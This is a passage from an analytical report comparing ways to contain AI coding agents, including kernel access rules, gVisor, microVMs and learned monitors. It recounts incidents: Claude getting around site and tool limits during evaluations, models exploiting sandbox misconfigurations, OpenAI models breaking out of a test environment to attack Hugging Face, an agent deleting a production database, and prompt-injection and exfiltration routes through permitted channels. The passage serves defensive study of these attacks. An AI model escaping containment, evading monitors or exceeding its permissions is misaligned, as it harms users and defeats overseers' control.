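After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The prompt had reached Claude as a user's instruction, but it could now reach other agents as planted content. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A defense based on who gave the instruction would have to handle these two cases differently, but a rule that protects the key file would work in both.

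### Fewer decisions for the user

Claude Code originally let Claude read files freely but asked the user before letting it write a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved 93 percent of these prompts, perhaps because most of the requests were harmless. But users also paid less attention as the prompts accumulated, so a feature meant to provide oversight could end up reducing it.

Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands could write only in the workspace and had no network access by default. Because the sandbox limited the damage a command could do, Claude Code could run most commands without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84 percent.

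This argument supports autonomy as much as safety. Anthropic writes that a tight perimeter lets a company relax its oversight of individual actions. The 84 percent figure measures the reduction in interruptions, not the harm prevented. Fewer interruptions also make Claude Code a more attractive product, so Anthropic had a reason to build the sandbox even if it did little for security. Still, if people approve nearly everything, a sandbox that leaves them fewer, more unusual requests to review probably makes better use of their attention.

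### Cutting off the live web

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a different kind of failure, one without an attacker. It sorts the cases into four groups: Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and briefed the White House.

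Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In the last two groups of cases, a website or Claude's own tool already had a restriction, and Claude treated it as an obstacle to its task. Anthropic could have tried to find out why and then trained the behavior away, and it may still do so. Removing the connection worked immediately and required no diagnosis. However, the company can't learn how a model behaves on the live web from tests without internet access.

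Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent evaluations of unreleased models. Among the evaluations that ran inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find models exploiting mistakes in how people had configured the sandbox, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

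That suggests the mechanisms are more reliable than the people who set them up. Anthropic's products show a similar pattern. Seccomp and the software that runs its virtual machines proved dependable, but a network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself let data out through an approved domain. Anthropic recommends standard components over custom ones because attackers have been testing them for much longer.

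### Four systems and one true mandatory policy

Most of the sandboxes that apply this argument do not use mandatory access control as Loscocco and colleagues defined it. The table shows what four of them use on Linux.

| System | What restricts the agent | Who sets the rules | Mandatory access control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Namespaces, plus a network proxy | The user, or an organization through managed settings | No |
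| Codex's sandbox | Namespaces and seccomp | The user, or an organization through managed settings | No |
| OpenShell on Red Hat's platform | Landlock, seccomp and namespaces, with SELinux beneath them | Administrators, with additions by individual teams | SELinux only |
| Sandlock | Landlock, seccomp and a supervising program | Whoever launches the commands | No |

With the first two systems, an organization can get much of the practical effect of a mandatory policy by requiring the sandbox and stopping developers from widening it. But the agent product reads those settings and builds the sandbox, so the settings don't restrict a developer who installs a different agent. An SELinux policy applies to every process with the relevant label, whichever software started it.

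### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic announced the sandbox in October 2025. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) explains why the sandbox restricts access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any keys it managed to read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change something on the machine that would give it network access.

On Linux, Claude Code runs commands through bubblewrap, a small tool that starts a program inside new namespaces. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, the sandboxing system that comes with macOS. Every script or program that a command starts remains under the same restrictions. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the default rules:

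- **Writing.** Commands can write in the current working directory and the directories inside it.
- **Reading.** Commands can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories.
- **Network.** Commands reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox. It allows approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

These defaults would not have reliably stopped the phishing exercise. Claude could still have read the keys unless a rule denied access to them. Trying to send them to an unfamiliar host would have triggered a prompt, but the employee answering it had just agreed to run the attacker's instructions. An organization can close both gaps by denying reads of the home directory outside the project and having the proxy block unapproved domains without prompting.

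The sandbox also restricts only the shell commands that Claude runs. It does not cover Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which rely on Claude Code's own permission checks. Nor does it cover hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a session, or MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools. Anthropic therefore says in its current documentation that the command sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work, and advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a version of the sandbox that wraps the entire process.

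By design, Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox, with the user's permission, if the sandbox caused it to fail. If the sandbox fails to start, commands run without it by default. Administrators can turn off the retries and change this default.

The version that wraps the whole process protects certain files that could later cause code to run, such as the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Which files it covers depends on the underlying mechanism. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the protection extends to projects the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the sandbox lists the protected files once, at launch, and doesn't cover anything created afterward. Anthropic tells Linux users to review such files after an unattended run.

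Because user namespaces expose more of the kernel, recent versions of Ubuntu include an AppArmor policy that stops bubblewrap from creating the ones it needs. Anthropic tells Ubuntu users to add a profile that exempts bubblewrap but not the commands run inside it. So on one of the most popular Linux systems, an administrator has to loosen the mandatory access control policy before the agent's sandbox can start.

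### Codex's sandbox

In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox mode controls what the agent can do, and the approval policy controls when it has to ask for approval. OpenAI lists three common sandbox modes: read-only, workspace-write, and danger-full-access, which removes all sandbox restrictions. In workspace-write, the usual mode for local work, commands can write in the project and in temporary directories but have no network access.

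According to OpenAI, every command that Codex runs starts inside the sandbox, as does any process that command starts. OpenAI relies on the operating system for this, so it had to build its own sandbox for Windows, which lacked a suitable equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

Codex on Linux now combines bubblewrap with seccomp. A year earlier it used Landlock and seccomp, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). The newer design better suits Codex's rule that commands can write in a project but not in a few directories inside it, including Git's records and Codex's own settings. Bubblewrap can place a read-only view of one directory inside a writable one, whereas Landlock can't make such an exception within a single set of rules.

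The cloud version of Codex runs each job in two phases. During setup, the machine can use the network to install software and has access to any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent begins, so the agent can't leak them even if it intends to or someone has manipulated it. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

OpenAI describes a stricter arrangement for its own staff. Administrators permit only the two restricted modes, so employees can't choose full access. A managed network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This is the closest OpenAI's use of Codex comes to mandatory control, although Codex itself still applies the policy. OpenAI sells Codex, and it describes how it intends the system to work but gives no figures on what the sandbox has stopped.

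### OpenShell and SELinux

OpenShell is an open-source system for running agents. NVIDIA develops it with backing from Red Hat, Google, GitHub, Docker and others. Red Hat has included an early preview in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI systems. OpenShell combines Landlock and seccomp with a network namespace that forces the agent's traffic through a checkpoint.

The checkpoint can apply different rules to different programs inside the same sandbox. In Red Hat's example, Node.js can reach GitHub's API but curl, a general-purpose data transfer tool, cannot. OpenShell identifies each program by a cryptographic fingerprint of its file, so renaming curl would not get around the rule. It also examines the chain of programs that led to the request.

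The agent never holds the keys to the services it uses. It sends language model requests to a placeholder address, and a supervisor outside the agent's reach adds the real key and forwards them. An agent that follows a planted instruction to look for the key will not find it, although it can still use the service while the supervisor forwards its requests.

Red Hat's accounts differ on where SELinux fits. The May 2026 article that describes the two features above puts it in the platform underneath OpenShell, where it restricts each container. A later Red Hat article lists it among OpenShell's own layers, while the announcement of the preview mentions only Landlock, seccomp and network namespaces. Most likely, SELinux comes with Red Hat's platform, and OpenShell does not add it to systems that lack it.

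According to Red Hat, an agent controlled by an attacker could read the system's password file, open a raw network socket and contact an outside server, but SELinux would block all three actions. Blocking the first two matters mainly if the agent has somehow obtained root, since ordinary permissions already prevent ordinary users from doing either. Whether SELinux blocks the third depends on the policy, since its usual network rules are based on port numbers.

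OpenShell's most unusual feature lets an agent request new network rules, which seems at odds with the slogan about a barrier that no model can negotiate with. Every sandbox starts with no outbound access. When the network checkpoint refuses a connection, the agent learns which rule is missing and can propose it. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and can give a reason for a rejection so that the agent can propose a narrower rule.

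For low-risk requests, an optional mode replaces the developer with a program that runs four fixed checks. One check looks for any rule that would let a program use a credential at a destination it couldn't previously reach. The checking program does not consider the agent's reasons for wanting access, so the decision stays intent-blind, but the policy is no longer fixed, and the agent helps write it. When a developer decides instead, the agent can try to persuade them.

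Red Hat, which sells a platform that includes these controls, sensibly advises assuming "that the agent will be compromised". Its marketing goes further, claiming that manipulating an agent can defeat controls in the application but not controls in the kernel. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that much of the AI industry runs on, promises in *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) that escaping the container won't bypass Landlock. Landlock's restrictions do attach to the process and stay with it if it leaves the container's namespaces. But NVIDIA's own security team lists kernel flaws among the risks that remain, and a serious enough flaw could defeat Landlock and the container together.

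### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers who want to confine each command an agent runs, without administrator rights and without noticeable delay. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay at the start of each one adds up. In their comparison, a command sandboxed with Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock adds roughly 5. Bubblewrap and a similar tool take about 30 milliseconds, a small virtual machine 100, and a Docker container that runs without administrator rights 300.

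Sandlock uses its supervising program only for decisions that Landlock and seccomp can't make in advance. It refuses an operation if neither the kernel rules nor the supervisor can decide safely.

Going through the supervisor adds a delay. In Wang and Zheng's test, exchanging a small message took 55 microseconds with the supervisor and 20 without it. A call to a language model usually takes at least a tenth of a second, so the delay would hardly affect an agent. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, which is small enough to satisfy Anderson's third condition, or nearly so, although the kernel it depends on is not small enough.

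The supervisor, which manages the agent, can also tighten the rules during a task. For example, installing a package requires the network, but running the tests afterward may not, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when it sees the tests start. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as a boundary, because hostile code can rename itself. The supervisor uses the name only as a cue to tighten the rules, which apply whatever the program is called.

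Developers can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files with no network access and pass its output to a second stage that can use the network but can't open those files. Sandlock enforces the division but does not examine what passes between the stages, so a manipulated first stage could still put private data into its output.

Wang and Zheng checked Sandlock with ten short tests, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories and connecting to a host not on the allowed list. All ten results matched the policy. These tests show that the rules work when a program simply makes a forbidden request, but not how Sandlock would fare against an agent searching for a way around it.

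The design rests on the claim that precise policy matters more than stronger isolation for agents on a developer's machine. Wang and Zheng argue that Linux already has the means of isolation and that the real problem is "deciding which policies should be enforced where." Containers and virtual machines isolate the agent more strongly, but the agent still needs some outside access to do its job, and those tools offer little control over which web requests it may make or when a permission should expire. The phishing exercise supports this view. Claude read a file it was allowed to read and made a connection it was allowed to make, so stronger isolation would have helped only if it had kept the keys out of Claude's reach.

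The claim also favors Sandlock, a fast, finely adjustable sandbox published by Multikernel Technologies, where Wang (2026) is founder and chief executive. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. Stronger isolation adds little under that assumption, which is a large part of why precision matters more in their argument. They accept that the balance changes when mutually hostile customers share a machine, and write that a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, "remains the right answer" in that case.

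## The case for separate machines and the case for monitors

A kernel rule protects Ana's cloud keys only if the kernel enforces it correctly and somebody knew in advance that the agent wouldn't need them. Some engineers doubt that the kernel will always enforce its rules correctly, so they would run the agent on a separate machine, or something close to one, to keep a flaw in the agent's kernel from exposing the host. Others doubt that anyone can decide in advance what a general-purpose agent may do, and want a monitor to assess its actions in context.

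### Why one kernel may not be enough

gVisor is a sandbox for untrusted code that came out of Google, and its developers put the objection to kernel rules bluntly. Seccomp, AppArmor, Landlock and namespaces reduce the number of ways a program can reach the kernel, but the program still talks to the same kernel that enforces the rules. It is therefore "only one system call away from host compromise." If one of the remaining calls has an exploitable flaw, an attacker can take over the kernel, and with it every rule the kernel enforces.

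gVisor's developers accept that allowing fewer system calls works when the administrator knows exactly which ones a program needs. But a coding agent runs compilers, package installers and scripts it has just written, and a filter loose enough for all of them exposes most of the kernel. A filter may also be impossible to make safe if it has to allow ioctl, a single call that programs use to send commands to many kinds of device. In the talk *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj (2026), an engineer who works on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, adds that a strict filter will sometimes block a legitimate tool, and users then have to wait for somebody to revise the filter.

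Red Hat, which promotes kernel rules for agents, made much the same concession in July 2026. Landlock, seccomp and OpenShell's network checkpoint all depend on a trustworthy kernel. The checkpoint runs on the same kernel as the agent, so an attack on that kernel could bypass or alter the checkpoint. Red Hat also thinks agents make such an attack more likely, because they routinely process text from strangers and run arbitrary commands.

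At an April 2026 panel reported by the online magazine Superuser, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser summed up the position as "If it's shared, it's vulnerable." The panel was about sandboxes for agents in general, but the speakers favored Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Two of the four speakers help lead that project.

### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor gives the agent an imitation of the Linux kernel. The imitation, called the Sentry, runs on the host as an ordinary program. When one of the agent's commands makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry does the work. If the command asks for its own process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and the host kernel never handles the request. If the command opens a file, the Sentry turns to a companion program, the Gofer, which can reach only the files that the operator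 chose to share.

The Sentry makes its own calls to the host kernel for some tasks, such as coordinating processes that wait for each other, but it never passes the agent's calls through. An attacker trying to reach the host would have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. gVisor's developers also wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels.

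gVisor puts a seccomp filter and namespaces around the Sentry, which may look odd after its developers' criticism of them. But the Sentry is one program with known and modest needs. Its filter can be tight, and the same filter works whatever the agent is doing inside. The criticism is really of using such rules on a program whose needs nobody can predict.

### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine gives the agent its own Linux kernel. The processor keeps this guest kernel apart from the host's, and a program on the host, called the hypervisor, gives it a virtual disk and network card. An agent that becomes root, or even takes over the guest kernel, controls only the virtual machine. To go further, it has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the part of the host kernel that supports virtualization.

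Kata Containers brings this to Kubernetes, the most common software for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups related containers into pods. Kata starts a small virtual machine for each pod and runs that pod's containers inside it, on the guest kernel. According to Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation*, an operator can switch an agent's sandbox to Kata by changing one setting.

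Bhardwaj explains that the "micro" in microVM describes the hypervisor and doesn't limit what the guest can do. Each virtual device is code on the host that receives input from the guest, so a hypervisor with fewer devices gives the agent less to attack. Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon Web Services announced in 2018, started with a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Developers can also confine each device separately, so the code behind the virtual disk can reach storage but not the network.

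Bhardwaj prefers microVMs to gVisor because models are getting better at finding and chaining flaws. He advises companies to start with microVMs and consider alternatives only if microVMs don't meet their needs. He reasons that engineers can often fix a slow sandbox, but a breach may permanently damage trust.

Some security researchers think ordinary virtual machines also fall short. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reached that conclusion after an agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but did not escape from Firecracker in the time it had. The firm recommends software with a minimal attack surface, least privilege, and active monitoring. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), Schneier endorsed the firm's view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much.

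gVisor's *Security Model* makes a related point from the other side. Code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, so virtualization hardware alone doesn't make a system safer. What matters in this argument is how much host code the agent can reach, and how well people have checked it. That is close to Anderson's condition that the enforcing mechanism be small enough to analyze.

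It also means that a virtual machine isn't automatically stronger than kernel rules. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for Macs, concedes that the comparison with Apple's Seatbelt depends on which attacks are considered and deserves its own study.

### What a second kernel costs

Delay is the most familiar drawback of separate machines, though it depends on how people use the sandbox. Wang and Zheng object that a microVM is too much machinery for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. They are right if every command gets a new machine. If one machine serves a whole session, the agent waits for startup only once, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that operators can keep a pool of machines already running. Memory overhead can also be small. *Firecracker* (2020) puts Firecracker's overhead at about 3 megabytes per virtual machine, compared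 with 131 for QEMU, an older hypervisor with many more features.

gVisor starts quickly but slows down programs that make many system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on a system for healthcare, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, and the overhead on reading files in sequence at 20 to 40 percent. Neither matters much beside a language model that takes half a second to three seconds to respond. They could matter more for compiling a large project. gVisor also lacks some Linux features, so some programs won't run in it.

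The inconveniences of virtual machines are more varied:

- Kata needs either a physical machine or a virtual one that can run another virtual machine inside it.
- Firecracker can't share a folder between host and guest, which is awkward for an agent that edits a project on somebody's laptop.
- Firecracker can't give the guest direct access to a graphics processor, and other hypervisors can do so only with some difficulty.
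- The host has to ask the guest to return unused memory and can't simply take it.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it didn't expect users to judge shell commands and wanted a boundary that didn't depend on them. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no process had the authority to exempt a command from its restrictions. This was an advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox can run a command without restrictions if a planted instruction or a tired user gets it to. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that talks to the model outside and kept code execution inside.

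Companies that considered Cowork also asked why their security software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The isolation that contained Claude also kept the security software out. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. On the *Superuser* panel, Kaiser raised the related worry that an operator can't rely on an agent to report its own actions truthfully. The Kubernetes project for agent sandboxes therefore collects its records from outside the sandbox, where it can observe how the sandbox runs but not what is in the agent's memory.

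Because of these drawbacks, Anthropic doesn't use one design everywhere. Code that Claude runs in the chat product runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, Cowork uses a virtual machine, and Claude Code uses the operating system's own sandboxing. Janet Kuo of Google told the panel that an ordinary container may be fine for an agent that only summarizes text.

A second kernel doesn't restrict what the agent does with the access it has. If Ana shares her home directory with the virtual machine, the agent can read her keys there, and if the machine has an open internet connection, the agent can send them out. Red Hat says that its own version of Kata treats the theft of secrets as normal network traffic. About two weeks after Bhardwaj's talk, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Stack,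 a technology news site, they got out through a flaw in an internal service for downloading software packages, which OpenAI had deliberately let them use. In its disclosures, OpenAI didn't identify a fault in the sandbox's design.

### When the same permission serves both purposes

Suppose Ana asks her agent to delete a database table left over from an abandoned feature, which requires a connection to the database and an account that can delete tables. The next day she asks it to speed up a slow page, and it decides to delete and rebuild the customer table. On both days the kernel handles a connection from the same program to the same database, so a fixed rule about the connection will be wrong on one of the two days, as in Gong and colleagues' example of deleting a file.

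An administrator could use the database's own permissions to protect the customer table. This helps if somebody foresaw which tables the agent would have to delete, but not when Ana wants the customer table deleted, perhaps because she has just moved it elsewhere.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, build a general argument on cases like this. In one of their examples, an agent that has to free up storage deletes the production database. The agent is still pursuing its user's goal, but that goal didn't authorize the deletion. They think a secure system has to check who issued a command, whether the overall task is authorized, whether each action serves that task, and whether information stays where it belongs, none of which can be determined from the text of the command.

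To support this, one of the papers went through all 45 attacks in two standard tests of prompt injection and found an innocent reason for taking the same action in every case. For example, emailing somebody's passport and bank details to an outsider might be theft or part of a visa application. The exercise shows that the action alone isn't enough to identify an attack, but not how often this ambiguity arises in practice, because unusual reasons counted as much as common ones.

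Least privilege is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent because it has no particular job until somebody types a request. Ordinary software rarely raised this problem. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, note that computers used to act in limited ways and settings, so policies that people wrote by hand were good enough. *Sapien* (2026) adds that such policies come from a program's fixed purpose. A web server serves web pages, and an administrator can work out what that requires. A general-purpose agent's only fixed purpose is to do what its user asks. If it can send money, it can pay a refund when the user asks for one, but it can also commit theft when she asked only for a summary of her inbox.

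Companies that make coding agents reach a similar conclusion from experience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent set about deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. A careful agent would need the same permissions to do what these users wanted.

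Anthropic also calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and many tasks need access to the network or the host. This burden leads people to write loose rules. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had approved every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program it writes.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

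The argument is stronger for long tasks. Siu and colleagues imagine a legal research agent that learns a witness's sealed identity while helping one lawyer on Monday. On Friday, a lawyer on another case asks an unrelated question, and the agent mentions the name. It had permission both to learn the name and to answer the question. Similarly, a $30,000 transfer split into payments of less than $10,000 looks ordinary to anyone who checks one payment at a time.

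Fixed rules can cover some of this. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from emailing outsiders after it has processed data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. A rule can therefore depend on earlier events without requiring any judgment about motives.

The people who want judgment reply that nobody can list the sequences that matter. An agent with 20 kinds of action has 8,000 possible sequences of three, nearly all of them harmless. Díaz and colleagues point out that the same two steps, reading a document and then sending an email, may be what the user asked for or a way to steal the document. The evidence may also be hard to find afterward. Anthropic observes that once planted instructions have led an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorized request.

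This is also their answer to Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries*, which praises kernel rules because a model's arguments can't change them. That helps with actions that should always be blocked. But if a task requires permission to delete, the kernel will allow a deletion without being able to check its purpose.

That doesn't mean a learned monitor has to make the decision. *Sapien* proposes having a language model write a policy for each task and then enforcing that policy mechanically, as do Tsai and Bagdasarian. Siu and colleagues think monitors that only scan text for signs of malice will never work well, because the same text can come from the user or from an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on a model's judgment. When an action would leave the sandbox, OpenAI's reviewing model considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect.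 Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

### Four points in dispute

Kernel rules can prevent serious harm that requires a file or destination the task doesn't need, and so can a virtual machine that leaves those things out. Neither helps much against harm done through access the agent must have, so the case for monitors that read context is strong if most serious harm happens that way.

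**The soundness of the kernel.** Supporters of kernel rules expect an up-to-date kernel that allows fewer system calls to withstand an agent's attacks, at least on a machine that one person uses. Supporters of separate machines expect capable agents to break through it, but they have to show that hypervisors would be more secure. Monitors also depend on the kernel, because an agent that controls the kernel beneath a monitor can switch the monitor off.

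Wang and Zheng think agents mainly need precise policies, but gVisor's developers say that reliably writing one for an unknown program can be "extremely difficult (if not impossible)". A separate machine makes the list of system calls less important, but somebody still has to choose which folders to share and which destinations to allow.

**Monitor errors.** A monitor can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. In the cases Anthropic's monitor missed, Anthropic found that it had usually identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Díaz and colleagues, who favor using models as monitors, accept that these can't give absolute guarantees. Whether that rules them out depends on how often they fail and whether an agent can keep trying until they do.

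### Combinations

Most of the companies that publish their designs use more than one kind of barrier. Google combines mechanical rules with models that look for signs of attack. OpenAI pairs its sandbox with the reviewing model. Red Hat recommends running OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine, and tested this by trying a data theft and a kernel attack against three otherwise identical setups. OpenShell alone stopped only the theft, Kata alone stopped only the kernel attack, and the two together stopped both. Red Hat chose one attack to suit each product, so the experiment is more an illustration of the argument than a test of it.

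The disagreement is about which barrier has to hold when the others fail. Bhardwaj relies on the boundary of the virtual machine, and Google on mechanical rules that limit the worst case, especially for irreversible actions. Anthropic relies on the environment around the agent, but says that the model's own defenses have to compensate where no such boundary is available. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automated check by default in place of most approval prompts since August 14, 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A developer who uses that default without a sandbox is relying on a learned monitor as the last barrier.

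## What the rules stop and what passes through permitted channels

Access rules work best against requests that a task never calls for. If Ana asks her agent to fix a bug on a web page, the agent doesn't need her tax return, her email or her firewall settings, so the kernel can deny access to all of them. But the agent does need to edit the project, download packages and exchange text with a language model, and it can do harm through each of these channels without breaking a rule.

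### Requests the kernel can refuse

Four kinds of action are rarely part of a coding task, and the kernel can refuse each outright. The middle column of the table assumes the agent runs under Ana's user ID with no special policy.

| Action | What ordinary permissions do | What can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Ana's keys, email or other private files | Allow it | SELinux, AppArmor or Landlock |
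| Connecting to an unapproved destination | Allow it | AppArmor, by address; SELinux and Landlock, by port; seccomp, only by blocking all internet connections |
| Inspecting the memory of another program that Ana is running | Often allow it | SELinux, AppArmor or Landlock; seccomp, for all programs at once |
| Changing system settings, such as loading a kernel module or mounting a disk | Refuse it unless the agent has become root | SELinux, AppArmor or seccomp, even for root |

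The third row is easy to forget. Ana's browser and password manager keep passwords in memory while they run. Linux can let a debugger read another program's memory if both run under the same user ID, although some versions restrict this further. A coding agent may have a good reason to debug the program it is writing, so the sensible rule lets it inspect only its own processes.

These refusals also limit the damage from human mistakes. Red Hat gives the example of DNS servers, which translate host names into addresses and copy records from one another. An attacker can use this copying to plant false addresses. If an administrator forgets to restrict this copying, SELinux's default policy still prevents the false records from overwriting the server's files. The rules that confine Apache likewise stop a visitor from using a flaw in it to fetch files from outside the website. In this case Apache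 is a legitimate program that someone has tricked, as is an agent that has followed a planted instruction.

In seccomp's simplest mode, the kernel lets a program only read, write and exit. ACM Queue's *Drill Bits* recommends this mode for compression, encryption and mathematical libraries, which turn an explicit input into an explicit output without needing to retain any state. A hijacked library can do very little in this mode, but it can still return a wrong answer because it must be allowed to output its results. A coding agent couldn't work under such a rule, so its policy has to permit far more, and each permission leaves the agent some choice about how to use it.

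### Four attacks on a Red Hat server

ADMIN's *Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (2025) reports a direct test of mandatory access control on a machine that runs an AI model. The testers installed ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, with a web interface through which other programs could send it images. They then simulated four attacks:

- modifying the model's files without authorization
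- running unauthorized workloads on the machine
- stealing files
- tampering with directories

The testers compared SELinux's permissive mode, where only ordinary permissions could stop an attack, with its enforcing mode. Their policies assigned SELinux users such as staff_u and file types such as public_content_t. They concluded that SELinux could block unauthorized access, modification and use of the machine's resources.

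The comparison is a good one because switching modes changes only what the kernel enforces. If an attack works in permissive mode and fails in enforcing mode, SELinux is the likely reason. ResNet-18 is an image classifier and not an agent, but that matters little. The experiment had an intruder trying to reach a model, whereas the worry about agents is that the model will try to reach other parts of the system, but the kernel checks a request to overwrite a protected file the same way in both cases.

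The results are weaker evidence of how often SELinux would help in practice. The testers chose attacks that a suitable policy forbids, and such a policy is fairly easy to write for a server that classifies images, because its requirements are simple and stable. All four attacks also involved access that the attacker wasn't supposed to have. An agent that steals a file has usually been given permission to read it, whether or not its work requires that access, and ADMIN's four scenarios don't include that kind of theft.

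### What an allowed request can contain

Suppose SELinux lets Ana's agent write to files of type agent_work_t. The agent can use that permission to fix the bug in the login page or to add a flaw that lets anyone log in as the administrator. The process, file and operation are the same in both cases, so the kernel allows both. The harm comes later, on another machine, when Ana's company puts the page online.

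A file can also do harm sooner than that. *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* (Karliner, 2026) reports that Pillar Security found trusted programs outside a sandbox acting on files that an agent had written inside it.

Requests to permitted services have the same problem. Ana's agent may need GitHub, where her company keeps its code, to fetch the latest version of the project. GitHub also lets people publish code, invite outsiders and delete projects. The kernel can check that a connection goes to an approved address, but it can't distinguish these requests because the connection is encrypted.

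TechTalks' *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent* describes how an attacker could expose sensitive data from NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, by manipulating the agent's outbound traffic. TechTalks still considers NemoClaw much safer than the usual alternative of running an agent directly on the user's machine with all of the user's access. Researchers have catalogued more than 30 vulnerabilities in popular code editors and agents without sandboxes. A sandbox with an open channel is still worth having because it leaves fewer channels to worry about.

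Credentials make an open channel more dangerous. A key to a cloud account might let its holder create machines, read customer data and delete backups, and the local kernel can't block any of this because it happens on the cloud company's computers. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* says that sandboxing offers no protection against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code. Now what?* adds that a microVM containing cloud credentials isn't meaningfully more secure than a container with the same ones. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in finding sandboxes insufficient, but their point about credentials follows from how sandboxes work.

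Pillar Security also lists command output as a channel specific to agents. When a command prints text, the program running the agent sends it to the language model, which often runs on another company's servers. In that case, anything the command can read and print leaves the machine. An administrator can't close this channel without stopping the agent, because the agent's next step depends on the output.

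### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote and wants to prevent the program from passing the data to anyone else. Access rules can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program must have this data to do its work.

Some ways of leaking this data are easy to recognize. The program might save it in a file that the program's author can open later, or send it in a message to another program. A mandatory policy can forbid both. SELinux, for instance, can limit a process to writing files that only the customer's own programs may read.

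Other leaks use a channel that has to exist. In Lampson's example, a service has to report to its owner how much to bill the customer, and a malicious program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount. Similarly, Ana's agent has to send the package service the name of the package it needs, and that name or the timing of the request could convey something else to anyone who can see the service's records.

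Lampson called the least obvious channels covert because nobody designed them to carry information. For example, one program can vary how busy the computer is, and another program on the same machine can read the changes as a signal. SELinux can't do much to stop this. A process doesn't open a labeled object when it uses more processor time, so there is no access for a rule to block.

Engineers can make such signals slower and less reliable, for example by limiting how precisely programs can measure time. A channel that carries one bit a minute would take years to leak a large database, but a single bit can be extremely valuable if it reveals, for example, whether a company will accept a takeover offer. A capable agent, unlike a clumsy program, can choose which fact to send. The amount of information that can escape is therefore a poor guide to the worst possible harm.

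Lampson also proposed rules for confinement, and one of them matters a lot for agents. If a confined program can call another program that isn't trusted, the second program must be confined too. Otherwise the first program can use the second to do what it isn't allowed to do itself.

Covert channels are mostly a concern for the future, or for places with very valuable secrets. In the two best-documented failures of this kind in agent systems, the agents used a service that people had deliberately made available to them, not a covert channel.

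### Files sent to an approved domain

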